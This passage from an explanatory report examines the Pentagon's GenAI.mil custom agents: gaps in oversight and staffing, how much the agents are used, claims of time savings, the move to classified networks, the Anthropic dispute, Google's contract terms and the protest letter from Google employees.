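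GAO's survey doesn't directly cover these agents. It asked ten parts of the department, including the military services, about one use of AI each. It ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, before GenAI.mil opened in December. One of the cases was "agentic AI," but it can't have been an agent made with the Pentagon's version of Agent Designer, which came out seven months after the survey ended. GAO also cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department.

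The answers still show something about how the department supervises AI. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said their offices hadn't identified any operational risks. Offices this uncertain about a single system they had chosen to discuss are unlikely to know much about hundreds of agents that their staff built in a few minutes each. The Air Force also said that suppliers of proprietary models reveal little about their data and algorithms, which is a problem with Gemini too.

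The staffing finding is more directly relevant because the same office runs GenAI.mil. Three people can't supervise three million potential builders. Filling all ten positions would barely change that, but it would give the office more capacity to write standards, choose which agents to test and investigate complaints.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both but may not act quickly. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, and Bot Mutiny reported that GAO's earlier workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026. By then Agent Designer had made the AI workforce harder to define, because a clerk who builds an agent for 200 colleagues is doing AI work without having an AI job.

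### Registering, approving and retiring custom agents

Officials can say how many agents exist and how often people use them, so the department must have some central record of them. Moon also described an Agent Registry, where administrators of Gemini for Government can see which agents are active and which data sources they use. It isn't public whether GenAI.mil has this feature or whether anyone reviews the list.

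The department's inventory of AI use cases isn't such a registry. It had 378 entries in February, before staff could build agents with Agent Designer, and CDAO officials thought the true number was higher. By November, staff had built more than half a million custom agents, according to a Google-sponsored page on Defense One. Listing every agent would make the inventory useless, but a single entry for GenAI.mil would hide the difference between an agent that formats minutes and one that estimates fuel for a convoy.

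The services have their own partial rules. To consolidate separate systems, the Navy gave its commands 15 days to report all current and planned generative AI capabilities to a task force, ExecutiveGov reported. It is unclear whether an agent on GenAI.mil counts as a capability. The Marine Corps assesses its AI, data and software portfolio every quarter, according to the Semper Admin Portal, but this may also cover only platforms, not individual agents.

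No public rule requires someone to approve a custom agent before its builder shares it. That is reasonable for most agents. If a sergeant needed a signature for an agent that turns notes into a checklist, he would go back to pasting a prompt into the chatbot, which carries the same risks and leaves less of a record. Approval makes more sense for agents that many people use, that query sensitive data, or whose output affects contracts, money or operations.

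There is no public rule for retiring agents either, and here the case for one is stronger. An agent can stay in use after its builder has moved to another assignment and the regulation in its files has been replaced. The department could ask owners to confirm twice a year that their agents are still correct, and turn off those that nobody confirms. This would take each owner a few minutes and would probably remove many abandoned experiments.

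As of early December 2026, no public report describes a GenAI.mil agent leaking data, being compromised by a prompt injection or causing serious harm through a mistake. This is mildly reassuring after nine months of heavy use, and fits with how little the agents could do on their own in the spring. But the department would have little reason to publicize a leak, and a wrong number in a staff estimate may never be traced to the agent that drafted it.

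## How much are the agents used, and do they save time?

Pentagon staff have built more than half a million agents, but in April 2026, the only month with detailed public figures, the average agent ran less than twice a week. Officials say AI saves the department a lot of time, but they don't mention agents in their best-known examples or give measurements for any of them.

### How many agents have staff built?

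Users built over 40,000 agents in the first week, according to the page Google sponsored on Defense One in November. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, had expected them to build a handful. An unnamed Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that staff had built over 103,000 by mid-April. The latest count, more than half a million since the launch, also comes from the page Google sponsored.

Google has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, and no official source gives the figure of half a million, but the department has made similar claims. In May, when the War Department announced agreements with AI companies for its classified networks, it said staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil. The CDAO used almost the same words on June 23.

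Half a million agents also fits the earlier pace. After the first-week rush, staff built about 16,000 agents a week until mid-April. Going from 103,000 to half a million by early November required about 14,000 a week. The department's wording in May was probably generous, since the April pace gives a total of about 140,000 at the start of May and 210,000 at the end.

One official count is much lower. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee on May 14 that GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000 agents through its "Agent Factory", a month after the other official had given 103,000. The testimony most likely used old numbers, since its counts of agents, users (1.2 million) and people trained (just over 30,000) all fit late March. Or "deployed" may cover only agents that their builders finished or shared, in which case more than 40,000 of the agents in the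 April count were drafts.

Articles from as late as September still give 100,000 agents. They repeat the spring figure, so they aren't evidence that building stopped.

### How often does anyone use them?

The official said that by mid-April staff had used agents in more than 1.1 million sessions and were averaging about 180,000 a week. A session is one use of one agent by one user. Across 103,000 agents, that is about 11 sessions per agent since the launch, and about 1.7 a week.

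The true average for agents built by staff may be even lower, because the official counted "agent sessions" in general, which probably includes the prebuilt agents. The count may also include builders' own tests, in which case someone who tried a new agent five times and then gave up on it added five sessions to the total.

Weekly use may already have been falling. A total of 1.1 million sessions in about five weeks averages 220,000 a week, well above the 180,000 that the official called the current average. Curiosity in the first days could explain the difference, as could sessions from before March 10 if the prebuilt agents were already available then.

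An average of 1.7 doesn't mean that a typical agent ran once or twice a week. The official explained that a popular agent may have thousands of sessions a week, while one person may use a niche agent a single time. In the invented breakdown below, the totals match the April figures:

| Kind of agent | Number of agents | Sessions per agent per week | Total sessions per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular across the department | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
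| Shared within a unit | 1,000 | 70 | 70,000 |
| Used only by its builder | 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 |
| Not used that week | 81,990 | 0 | 0 |
| **All agents** | **103,000** | **1.7** | **180,000** |

In this example, ten agents account for more than a quarter of all use, and about 80 percent of agents go unused. Actual use could be more or less concentrated, but a few agents probably get much of the use while many get none, because people can build an agent in minutes and don't have to keep using it.

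The number of agents ever built is a poor measure of how useful they are, since it can keep rising while use stays flat. But an idle agent isn't necessarily a failure. An officer who builds one for her monthly read-ahead has no reason to open it the rest of the month. Even an abandoned agent wastes little, and its builder may have learned something from it.

The department could show the real split with a few numbers:

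- how many agents had at least one session in the past 30 days
- the median number of sessions per agent, which a few very popular agents can't pull up
- the share of all sessions that went to the top 1 percent of agents
- how many agents have regular users other than their builder
- how many agents people still use three months after building them

The department probably already has the data for all five, because it has to record which user opened which agent to count sessions as the official defined them.

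There is no public session count from after the spring, so the public record doesn't show whether the half a million agents in November get more use than the 103,000 in April. On May 22, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported more than 870,000 agent sessions, citing a LinkedIn post from Emil Michael's office. That is fewer than the 1.1 million from mid-April, so the post was probably several weeks old.

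### How many people use agents?

The department hasn't published the share of GenAI.mil users who use agents each week, but the April figures set an upper limit. If each of the 180,000 weekly agent sessions had come from a different person, the share would have been 15 percent of the 1.2 million people who had used GenAI.mil by then. Some people surely used agents several times that week, so the real share was lower.

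The ordinary chatbot was used far more. The same LinkedIn post listed more than 57 million prompts and 6.9 million uploaded documents alongside the 870,000 agent sessions. Prompts and sessions aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many prompts, but even at ten prompts per session, agents would account for only about 15 percent of the prompts.

### Daily, weekly and total users

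User figures for GenAI.mil cover everyone who has opened the platform, including people who asked the chatbot one question and never came back. Officials have given them in press releases, in congressional hearings such as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), and in talks such as the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). They don't all measure the same thing:

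| What the speaker described | Figure | Date in 2026 and source |
|---|---|---|
| People who have used it so far | 1.1 million | February, Pentagon official to DefenseScoop |
| | 1.2 million | March, Engadget; April, Jacob Glassman, DefenseScoop |
| | 1.4 million | May 19, Michael, Senate Armed Services Committee |
| | 1.6 million | June 23, CDAO |
| | 1.7 million | September 22, James Mazol, Harper |
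| People using AI "every day" | 1.5 million | June 12, Michael, Hudson Institute |
| People using it nearly every day | About 500,000 | September 22, Mazol, Harper |
| Users in one week | Over 2 million | September, Graham |

Michael's June 12 claim of 1.5 million daily users is almost certainly wrong. He had told the Senate less than four weeks earlier that 1.4 million people "have used" the tools, and the CDAO gave 1.6 million for the same measure eleven days after his claim. Since 1.5 million falls between those two figures, he probably quoted the running total and added "every day" in passing.

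The number of prompts supports this reading. If 1.3 million people had sent 57 million prompts since December, they averaged about 44 each. Someone who worked with a chatbot every day would send hundreds in that time. Use could have grown by June, but hardly by enough to make nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform a daily user. In September, Michael's deputy, Mazol, estimated that about half a million people used it "pretty much every day".

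*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported Michael's remark as 1.5 million daily users. DefenseScoop quoted him in full in *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) and made the better choice by leaving "daily" out of the headline.

The September figures are harder to reconcile. Mazol said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the platform since it opened. Within two days, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week. A weekly count can't exceed the total, so at least one figure is out of date or counts something else.

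Mazol's total may be out of date. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported nearly the same number in early July. From February to July, the platform gained about 120,000 users a month. At that rate, the total would have reached roughly 2 million by late September, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have added more.

But that would explain only a *total* of 2 million users. For the weekly figure to be right as well, almost everyone who had ever used the platform must have used it in the same week. Interest in the new models may have surged, or the platform may have counted people twice if they used both Gemini and ChatGPT. Until the department explains its method, it is safer to say that about 2 million people have tried the platform than that 2 million use it every week.

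Mazol's estimate of half a million people is probably the most informative number, because it describes regular use. It is also the roughest, since he introduced it with "I would say" and described people who "seem to be" using AI almost daily. They would make up about 30 percent of the people who, by his count, had used the platform, and one in six of the department's 3 million personnel.

#### The starting point and the size of the workforce

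Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, compared June's figure of 1.5 million people with the 80,000 AI users Michael had counted in December. According to Mazol, those 80,000 were people who used generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025, with models built by the Air Force's research laboratory and others. The increase is real and very large, but the percentage compares users of those older tools with everyone who had ever opened GenAI.mil.

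Michael told the Senate that the department had 3 million people and told the Hudson Institute that it had 3.5 million. GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users are 57 percent of the first figure and 49 percent of the second, so whether "most" of the department has tried the platform depends on who counts as staff.

Full adoption isn't a sensible goal. Glassman, the deputy assistant secretary, pointed out that the department employs many mechanics, who have less use for a chatbot than desk workers do. He told DefenseScoop that he cared less about the share of users than about the resulting efficiencies.

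### The report to Congress that took five hours

Michael said in his June talk that the tool could do a yearly report to Congress in five hours, when it would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. According to the Hudson Institute's transcript, he was describing how staff discover uses for the tool, and he spoke as if he were a staff member uploading the papers for the report and asking for a draft.

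In the transcript, this reads more like an illustration than the result news accounts took it to be. Michael didn't name a report, an office or a date, and he may have been describing a typical or hypothetical case. He didn't mention an agent either. The ordinary chatbot could write a draft from uploaded papers from the day GenAI.mil opened, three months before Agent Designer arrived.

He also didn't say what the hours include. Much of the work on a report to Congress may consist of getting figures from other offices, settling disagreements and collecting approvals, and writing the draft faster wouldn't shorten that work. If the 200 hours cover all of it and the five hours cover only the draft, the comparison overstates the time saved.

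The other gap is the time spent checking. If a team needs 40 hours to compare the draft with its sources and correct it, the report takes 45 hours and the saving falls from 195 hours to 155, which would still be excellent. If the team finds a wrong figure in the middle of an argument and has to rewrite half the report, the saving may be much smaller.

In a department of three million people, large time savings would have to come from ordinary tasks that many people do every day. Reports to Congress are a good target for AI because they are long, repetitive and numerous. Congress required about 1,400 of them from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO data that Rogelberg cites. But even if AI saved 195 hours on each report, the total would be 273,000 hours, or the yearly work of about 130 full-time employees.

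### The best report in five years

At a conference in April, Glassman gave a real example, in which one of his teams owed Congress a report and had fewer people than usual to write it. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. According to DefenseScoop, the team told him about a week later that it was "the best report we've written in the past five years."

This is better evidence than Michael's example, but mainly about quality. Glassman didn't say how long the report normally takes, so we can't tell how much time the team saved. He also didn't say which report it was, whether the team used an agent or only the chatbot, or how long it spent checking.

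The team judged its own work. Its members had presumably read the earlier reports, so they were knowledgeable judges, but they were reporting to a superior who had told them to use the tool and who promotes it in public. A model's fluent prose can also make a report seem better than it is. A more convincing test would be to give congressional staff who use such reports the new one and two older ones, with the dates removed, and ask which best answers their questions.

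Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains. He compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs and Microsoft Word. He is right that nobody can put one reliable number on the effect of a tool that three million people may use in thousands of ways, but measuring a single task is much easier. His team could have recorded its hours on this year's report and compared them with last year's.

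The department's other claims are broader and even harder to check. The War Department in May and the CDAO in June both issued releases crediting staff with "cutting many tasks from months to days", but neither release named a task. When an office task takes months, most of that time is usually spent waiting for someone. Finishing it in days would be valuable, but the hours people spend working on it could stay almost the same.

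Michael also told his Hudson Institute audience that the department does case studies of what people use the platform for and then spreads those uses. The case studies could contain useful evidence, but officials haven't cited any measured results from them. The department didn't respond when Rogelberg asked whether AI was producing benefits.

### Staff cuts and pressure

GenAI.mil arrived while the department was losing people. The Trump administration's Deferred Resignation Program had offered federal employees several months of pay if they agreed to leave. "We lost some really, really good people," Glassman said, adding that the downward pressure on staffing would continue. The war with Iran added work at the same time.

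This makes time savings more valuable but harder to prove. If a team of ten loses three members and still delivers its ten reports, output per person rises by 43 percent. AI may be the reason, but the remaining seven may also have worked longer hours, dropped other tasks or checked less carefully. Glassman's story is ambiguous in the same way, since a short-staffed team under a deadline may have skipped steps that added little.

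Staff are also under pressure to use the tools. Hegseth told everyone to log in and work the platform into their routines. Glassman said staff are "pressurized to use it" and described the department's leaders as "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. User counts don't distinguish people who open the chatbot because the secretary expects it from people who depend on it.

Pressure can also distort the opinions people give of the tool. An employee worried about the next round of cuts has little reason to tell a superior that the chatbot wasted an afternoon. But if Mazol's estimate is about right, half a million people use the platform nearly every day, and pressure alone doesn't explain that. Most of them probably find it useful for something.

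### Evidence from other offices

Trials in the British government give a better idea of what to expect. In late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), its report on the trial, found that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The sample was large, but this is the users' own estimate, and people are often poor at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

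The UK Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at the same product. It ran a trial with 1,000 licenses from October to December 2024 and published its evaluation in 2025. As well as asking staff about their experience, the evaluators observed a small number of people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. The results differed by task:

| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
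|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a report | Faster | Better |
| Writing an email | Slightly faster | Better |
| Making slides | About seven minutes faster | Worse |
| Analyzing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

The evaluators didn't find robust evidence that the time savings were making the department more productive, but users were still mostly satisfied with Copilot. In their trial diaries, users reported saving time on data analysis, the task on which the observed users were slower.

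These trials tested an assistant from 2024. The models now on GenAI.mil are far more capable, especially with data, so the poor results for slides and spreadsheets may no longer hold. But the gap between what users reported and what observers measured is a problem with the method that a better model doesn't remove, and it is a good reason to be careful with stories like Glassman's.

Research on private companies is similarly mixed. Rogelberg cites analysts who found that AI saves workers up to an hour a day but that productivity has risen modestly or not at all, because too few companies use it. Adoption may be wider at the Pentagon, which gave the tool to everyone at once.

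If half a million regular users each saved 26 minutes a day, the department would gain about 217,000 hours every working day, equal to some 27,000 full-time employees. This assumes that both the British estimate and Mazol's are correct, and that people spend the saved time on useful work. If the daily saving were ten minutes higher or lower, the total would change by more than 10,000 employees.

None of this research separates agents from chatbots. The department could measure what the agents add by randomly assigning units to write a common document, such as an after-action report, without AI, with the chatbot, or with a shared agent. Each unit would record all its hours, including time spent on checking and corrections, and reviewers who don't know which method each unit used would grade the reports.

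## How has the offer changed since March 2026, and who objected?

Since March 2026, the Pentagon has added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil and signed agreements with eight companies, including Google, to use AI on its classified networks. As of early December, no public evidence shows that Agent Designer runs on those networks. More than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified work, but their request didn't cover unclassified office tools such as the prebuilt agents.

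### The move to classified networks

On the day of the release, Emil Michael told Bloomberg that the department was starting the agents on unclassified networks because most users were there, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret." He also mentioned talks with Google about the classified networks.

On May 1, the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns Grok's developer, xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 (secret) and Impact Level 7, which includes top secret data, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) lists only seven companies, omitting Oracle, but Oracle (2026) confirmed its agreement in a press release.

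Michael told CNBC that the department wanted open-source models, proprietary models, and infrastructure from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so the eight agreements don't mean eight new chatbots. According to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026), officials didn't say when the products would arrive, what the contracts were worth, or which models would go first. They also didn't answer DefenseScoop's request for more information, so it was unclear whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on classified networks.

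By September, OpenAI's and xAI's models were in use on at least one classified system, Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that helps the military sort and analyze intelligence. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael didn't say whether anyone was using Gemini there.

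Wider access was still a plan. On September 22, Michael's deputy, James Mazol, said the department was "going to proliferate" advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks and its special access programs, which have even tighter restrictions, Harper reported. He didn't mention Agent Designer. A Gemini model could run on a classified network without Agent Designer, so even a confirmed Gemini launch there wouldn't show that the tool was available.

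Office agents could be more useful on classified networks than on GenAI.mil. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that much of the department's work consists of read-aheads, rigid forms and talking points. On a classified network, an agent could draft a staff estimate from the real figures, which staff may not enter on GenAI.mil, but a mistake could then affect a real operation. Kahn said the department should next train users not to delegate too much to the machine.

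### The dispute with Anthropic

The eight agreements allow "lawful operational use", close to the wording Anthropic had refused in February. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Hegseth then declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on March 6, four days before the Agent Designer release, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. A district judge ruled for the company in August, Vincent reported, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider,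 and in late November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to an October 5 BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

Google's agents were probably not a replacement for Claude, despite the timing. Claude had never been on GenAI.mil, and Gemini had been there since December. The dispute mattered more for classified work, where the department had depended on Anthropic.

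### What Google agreed to

The news site The Information reported in late April that Google had signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its AI on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

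Reuters couldn't verify these details. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that the phrase about lawful purposes came from a single anonymous source and that Google had never confirmed the terms. It also isn't public whether the same terms apply to the unclassified agents.

If the reported wording is right, the two limits are weak. "Should not be used for" expresses an expectation, and experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said it places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI read the terms as requiring Google to remove a technical safeguard if it blocks something lawful that the government wants to do. He said OpenAI's contract seemed to include a firmer guarantee against some domestic surveillance, but cautioned that the parts OpenAI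 had not published might undermine it.

Legal experts told Fortune that US authorities can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and use AI to combine it. The result could amount to mass surveillance even though each step is legal. A contract that permits any lawful purpose doesn't clearly rule this out.

### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the platform in early July. ChatGPT arrived almost two months late, on August 31, the same day as Grok. Both are cleared for Impact Level 5, like Gemini.

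The department's announcements, which Lopez quotes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, show that ChatGPT and Grok both come with ways to save a routine. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT has custom GPTs, which are agents in the basic sense. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use the product for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. Grok has projects, customizable workspaces and "reusable playbooks", which are meant to capture an organization's knowledge. A playbook sounds like a saved procedure, but the department didn't explain how it works. The announcements don't mention schedules or subagents for either product.

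In September, an unnamed US official disputed that the platform offers real agents, telling Vincent, "I can't build agents." The official also complained about having no API access and no AI in the inbox, and said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems.

Taken literally, the remark about agents is wrong, because staff had by then been building agents on GenAI.mil for six months, and in July the GenAI.mil Task Force had taught sailors in Hawaii to build them. The official probably meant agents that can act in other systems, which Silas Schaeffer had found missing in the spring. The comparison of 20 minutes with four hours is one person's estimate, and it covers slow government systems as well as the AI model.

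### Can staff move their agents?

No public announcement describes a way to transfer an agent from Agent Designer to ChatGPT or Grok. Staff can rebuild one by hand, and for a simple agent this shouldn't take long. For a custom GPT, the work would look roughly like this:

| Part of the Google agent | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Copy the text and adapt it to the new model |
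| Reference files | Upload them again |
| Subagents | Combine their instructions, or build separate GPTs |
| Schedule | Start the task by hand, unless ChatGPT on GenAI.mil gets a scheduling feature |
| Sharing | Give colleagues access again, if the Pentagon's version allows it |
| Tests | Repeat all of them |

The officer with the monthly maintenance read-ahead could copy her instructions and upload the blank template in a few minutes. She would then have to rerun the June and April papers, because a different model might treat "shipped" as "finished" even though Gemini followed her rule. The Marine's Power Platform agent would need more work, because many of its rules are specific to Gemini 2.5 Pro and another model may make different mistakes.

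### Half a million agents and one supplier

By November, staff had built more than half a million agents with Google's tool. A customer who can't easily leave a vendor has less power to negotiate the price or terms when a contract comes up for renewal. The War Department promised in its May announcement to build systems that prevent this problem, known as vendor lock-in.

A rough calculation suggests that the agents alone create only moderate lock-in. If rebuilding and testing each one took 30 minutes, moving all 500,000 would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 120 people. At an assumed $60 an hour, that would cost $15 million. If only one agent in five were still in use, moving those would cost $3 million. Google's 2025 contract with the CDAO was worth up to $200 million, so a large enough price difference could justify the move.

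The calculation leaves out harder cases, such as an agent whose builder has left without anyone else knowing which tests the agent passed. Lock-in will also grow if Google's agents gain connectors to email and shared files, because switching suppliers would require new permissions and security checks for each connection. The department could reduce the problem now by requiring a standard export format for instructions and files. Owners of important agents can protect themselves by keeping a copy of the instructions and test cases outside the tool.

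Besides the risk over price, a supplier can fall behind its competitors, change its products or fall out with the government. Michael told reporters in September that, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely solely on one model. He gave Gemini as an example of a model that might fail to keep up.

The removal of Claude shows how long a forced change can take. The department gave itself 180 days, until early September, but about 10 percent of the classified work still hadn't moved by September 10. Those were large systems with professional engineers. Most agents on GenAI.mil are probably much simpler, but hundreds of thousands of users with other jobs would have to move them. Since August, those users have at least had two other products to move to on the same platform.

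### The letter from Google employees

On April 27, shortly before the news of the classified contract, hundreds of Google employees sent a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. They wrote that they were "deeply concerned" about the negotiations with the Defense Department and that, as people who work on AI, they knew that "these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

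The Next Web reported more than 580 signatures, including those of over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reported more than 600, many from Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune a week later that the number had reached about a thousand.

The letter asked Google to refuse all classified work and named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as dangers, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Refusing only certain uses wouldn't satisfy the signers, because they expected to be unable to see what the military did with the models. The organizers emphasized how opaque classified work is in a statement quoted by The News (2026).

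This objection applies much less to the agents on GenAI.mil. Outsiders can't see most of what happens there either, but the work is unclassified, and the agents' known tasks are office work such as budgets and meeting notes. The rules also restrict the personal information that staff may enter, which makes the platform a poor tool for mass surveillance. The employees' warning that AI makes mistakes still applies to office agents.

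The unclassified agents are also connected, less directly, to classified work. Experience with them could make the military readier to use similar agents for classified tasks, and Michael presented the March release as the first step in that direction. Someone can still accept the meeting-notes agent and oppose the next step.

The DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune was worried mainly about precedent. He said that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone, but that contracts for "all lawful purposes" could set the terms for future systems better suited to weapons. He also said that many staff didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it internally.

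Outside Google, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called the company's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, and regretted that it had received less public debate. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over an earlier military project, said it was unsurprising that people who work on general-purpose technology were uneasy about contributing to military targeting.

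### Project Maven and Google's AI principles

She had resigned over Project Maven, in which Google's AI analyzed drone surveillance footage for the Pentagon. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition, Google let the contract lapse and Palantir took over the work, according to Tom's Hardware. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed that pledge in February 2025.

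Employees had less influence in 2026. Laura Nolan said that layoffs had weakened their position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize. Google could also point to OpenAI and xAI, which had accepted similar terms, and to what had happened to Anthropic after it refused.

### How Google and the Pentagon replied

A Google spokesman defended the work, saying the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. He called providing access to its commercial models on standard terms a "responsible approach" to supporting national security, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026) reported that Kent Walker, Google's president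 of global affairs, also responded to the employees' concerns. A staff memo said that Google "proudly" works with the military and plans to continue.

Google still turns down some weapons work. According to Tom's Hardware, the company left a $100 million Pentagon program on drone swarms, officially for lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review.

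The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but wanted to be free to use AI for any lawful purpose. Its stated position is close to those of Google and the employees who signed the letter, but they disagree about who should enforce the limits. The Pentagon would leave that to the law and the government's own oversight, and there is a reasonable case that a private company shouldn't be able to veto lawful military decisions. But Google didn't explain in its reply how it would find out if the military crossed one of the lines on a classified network, which was the employees' main reason for asking it to stay out.
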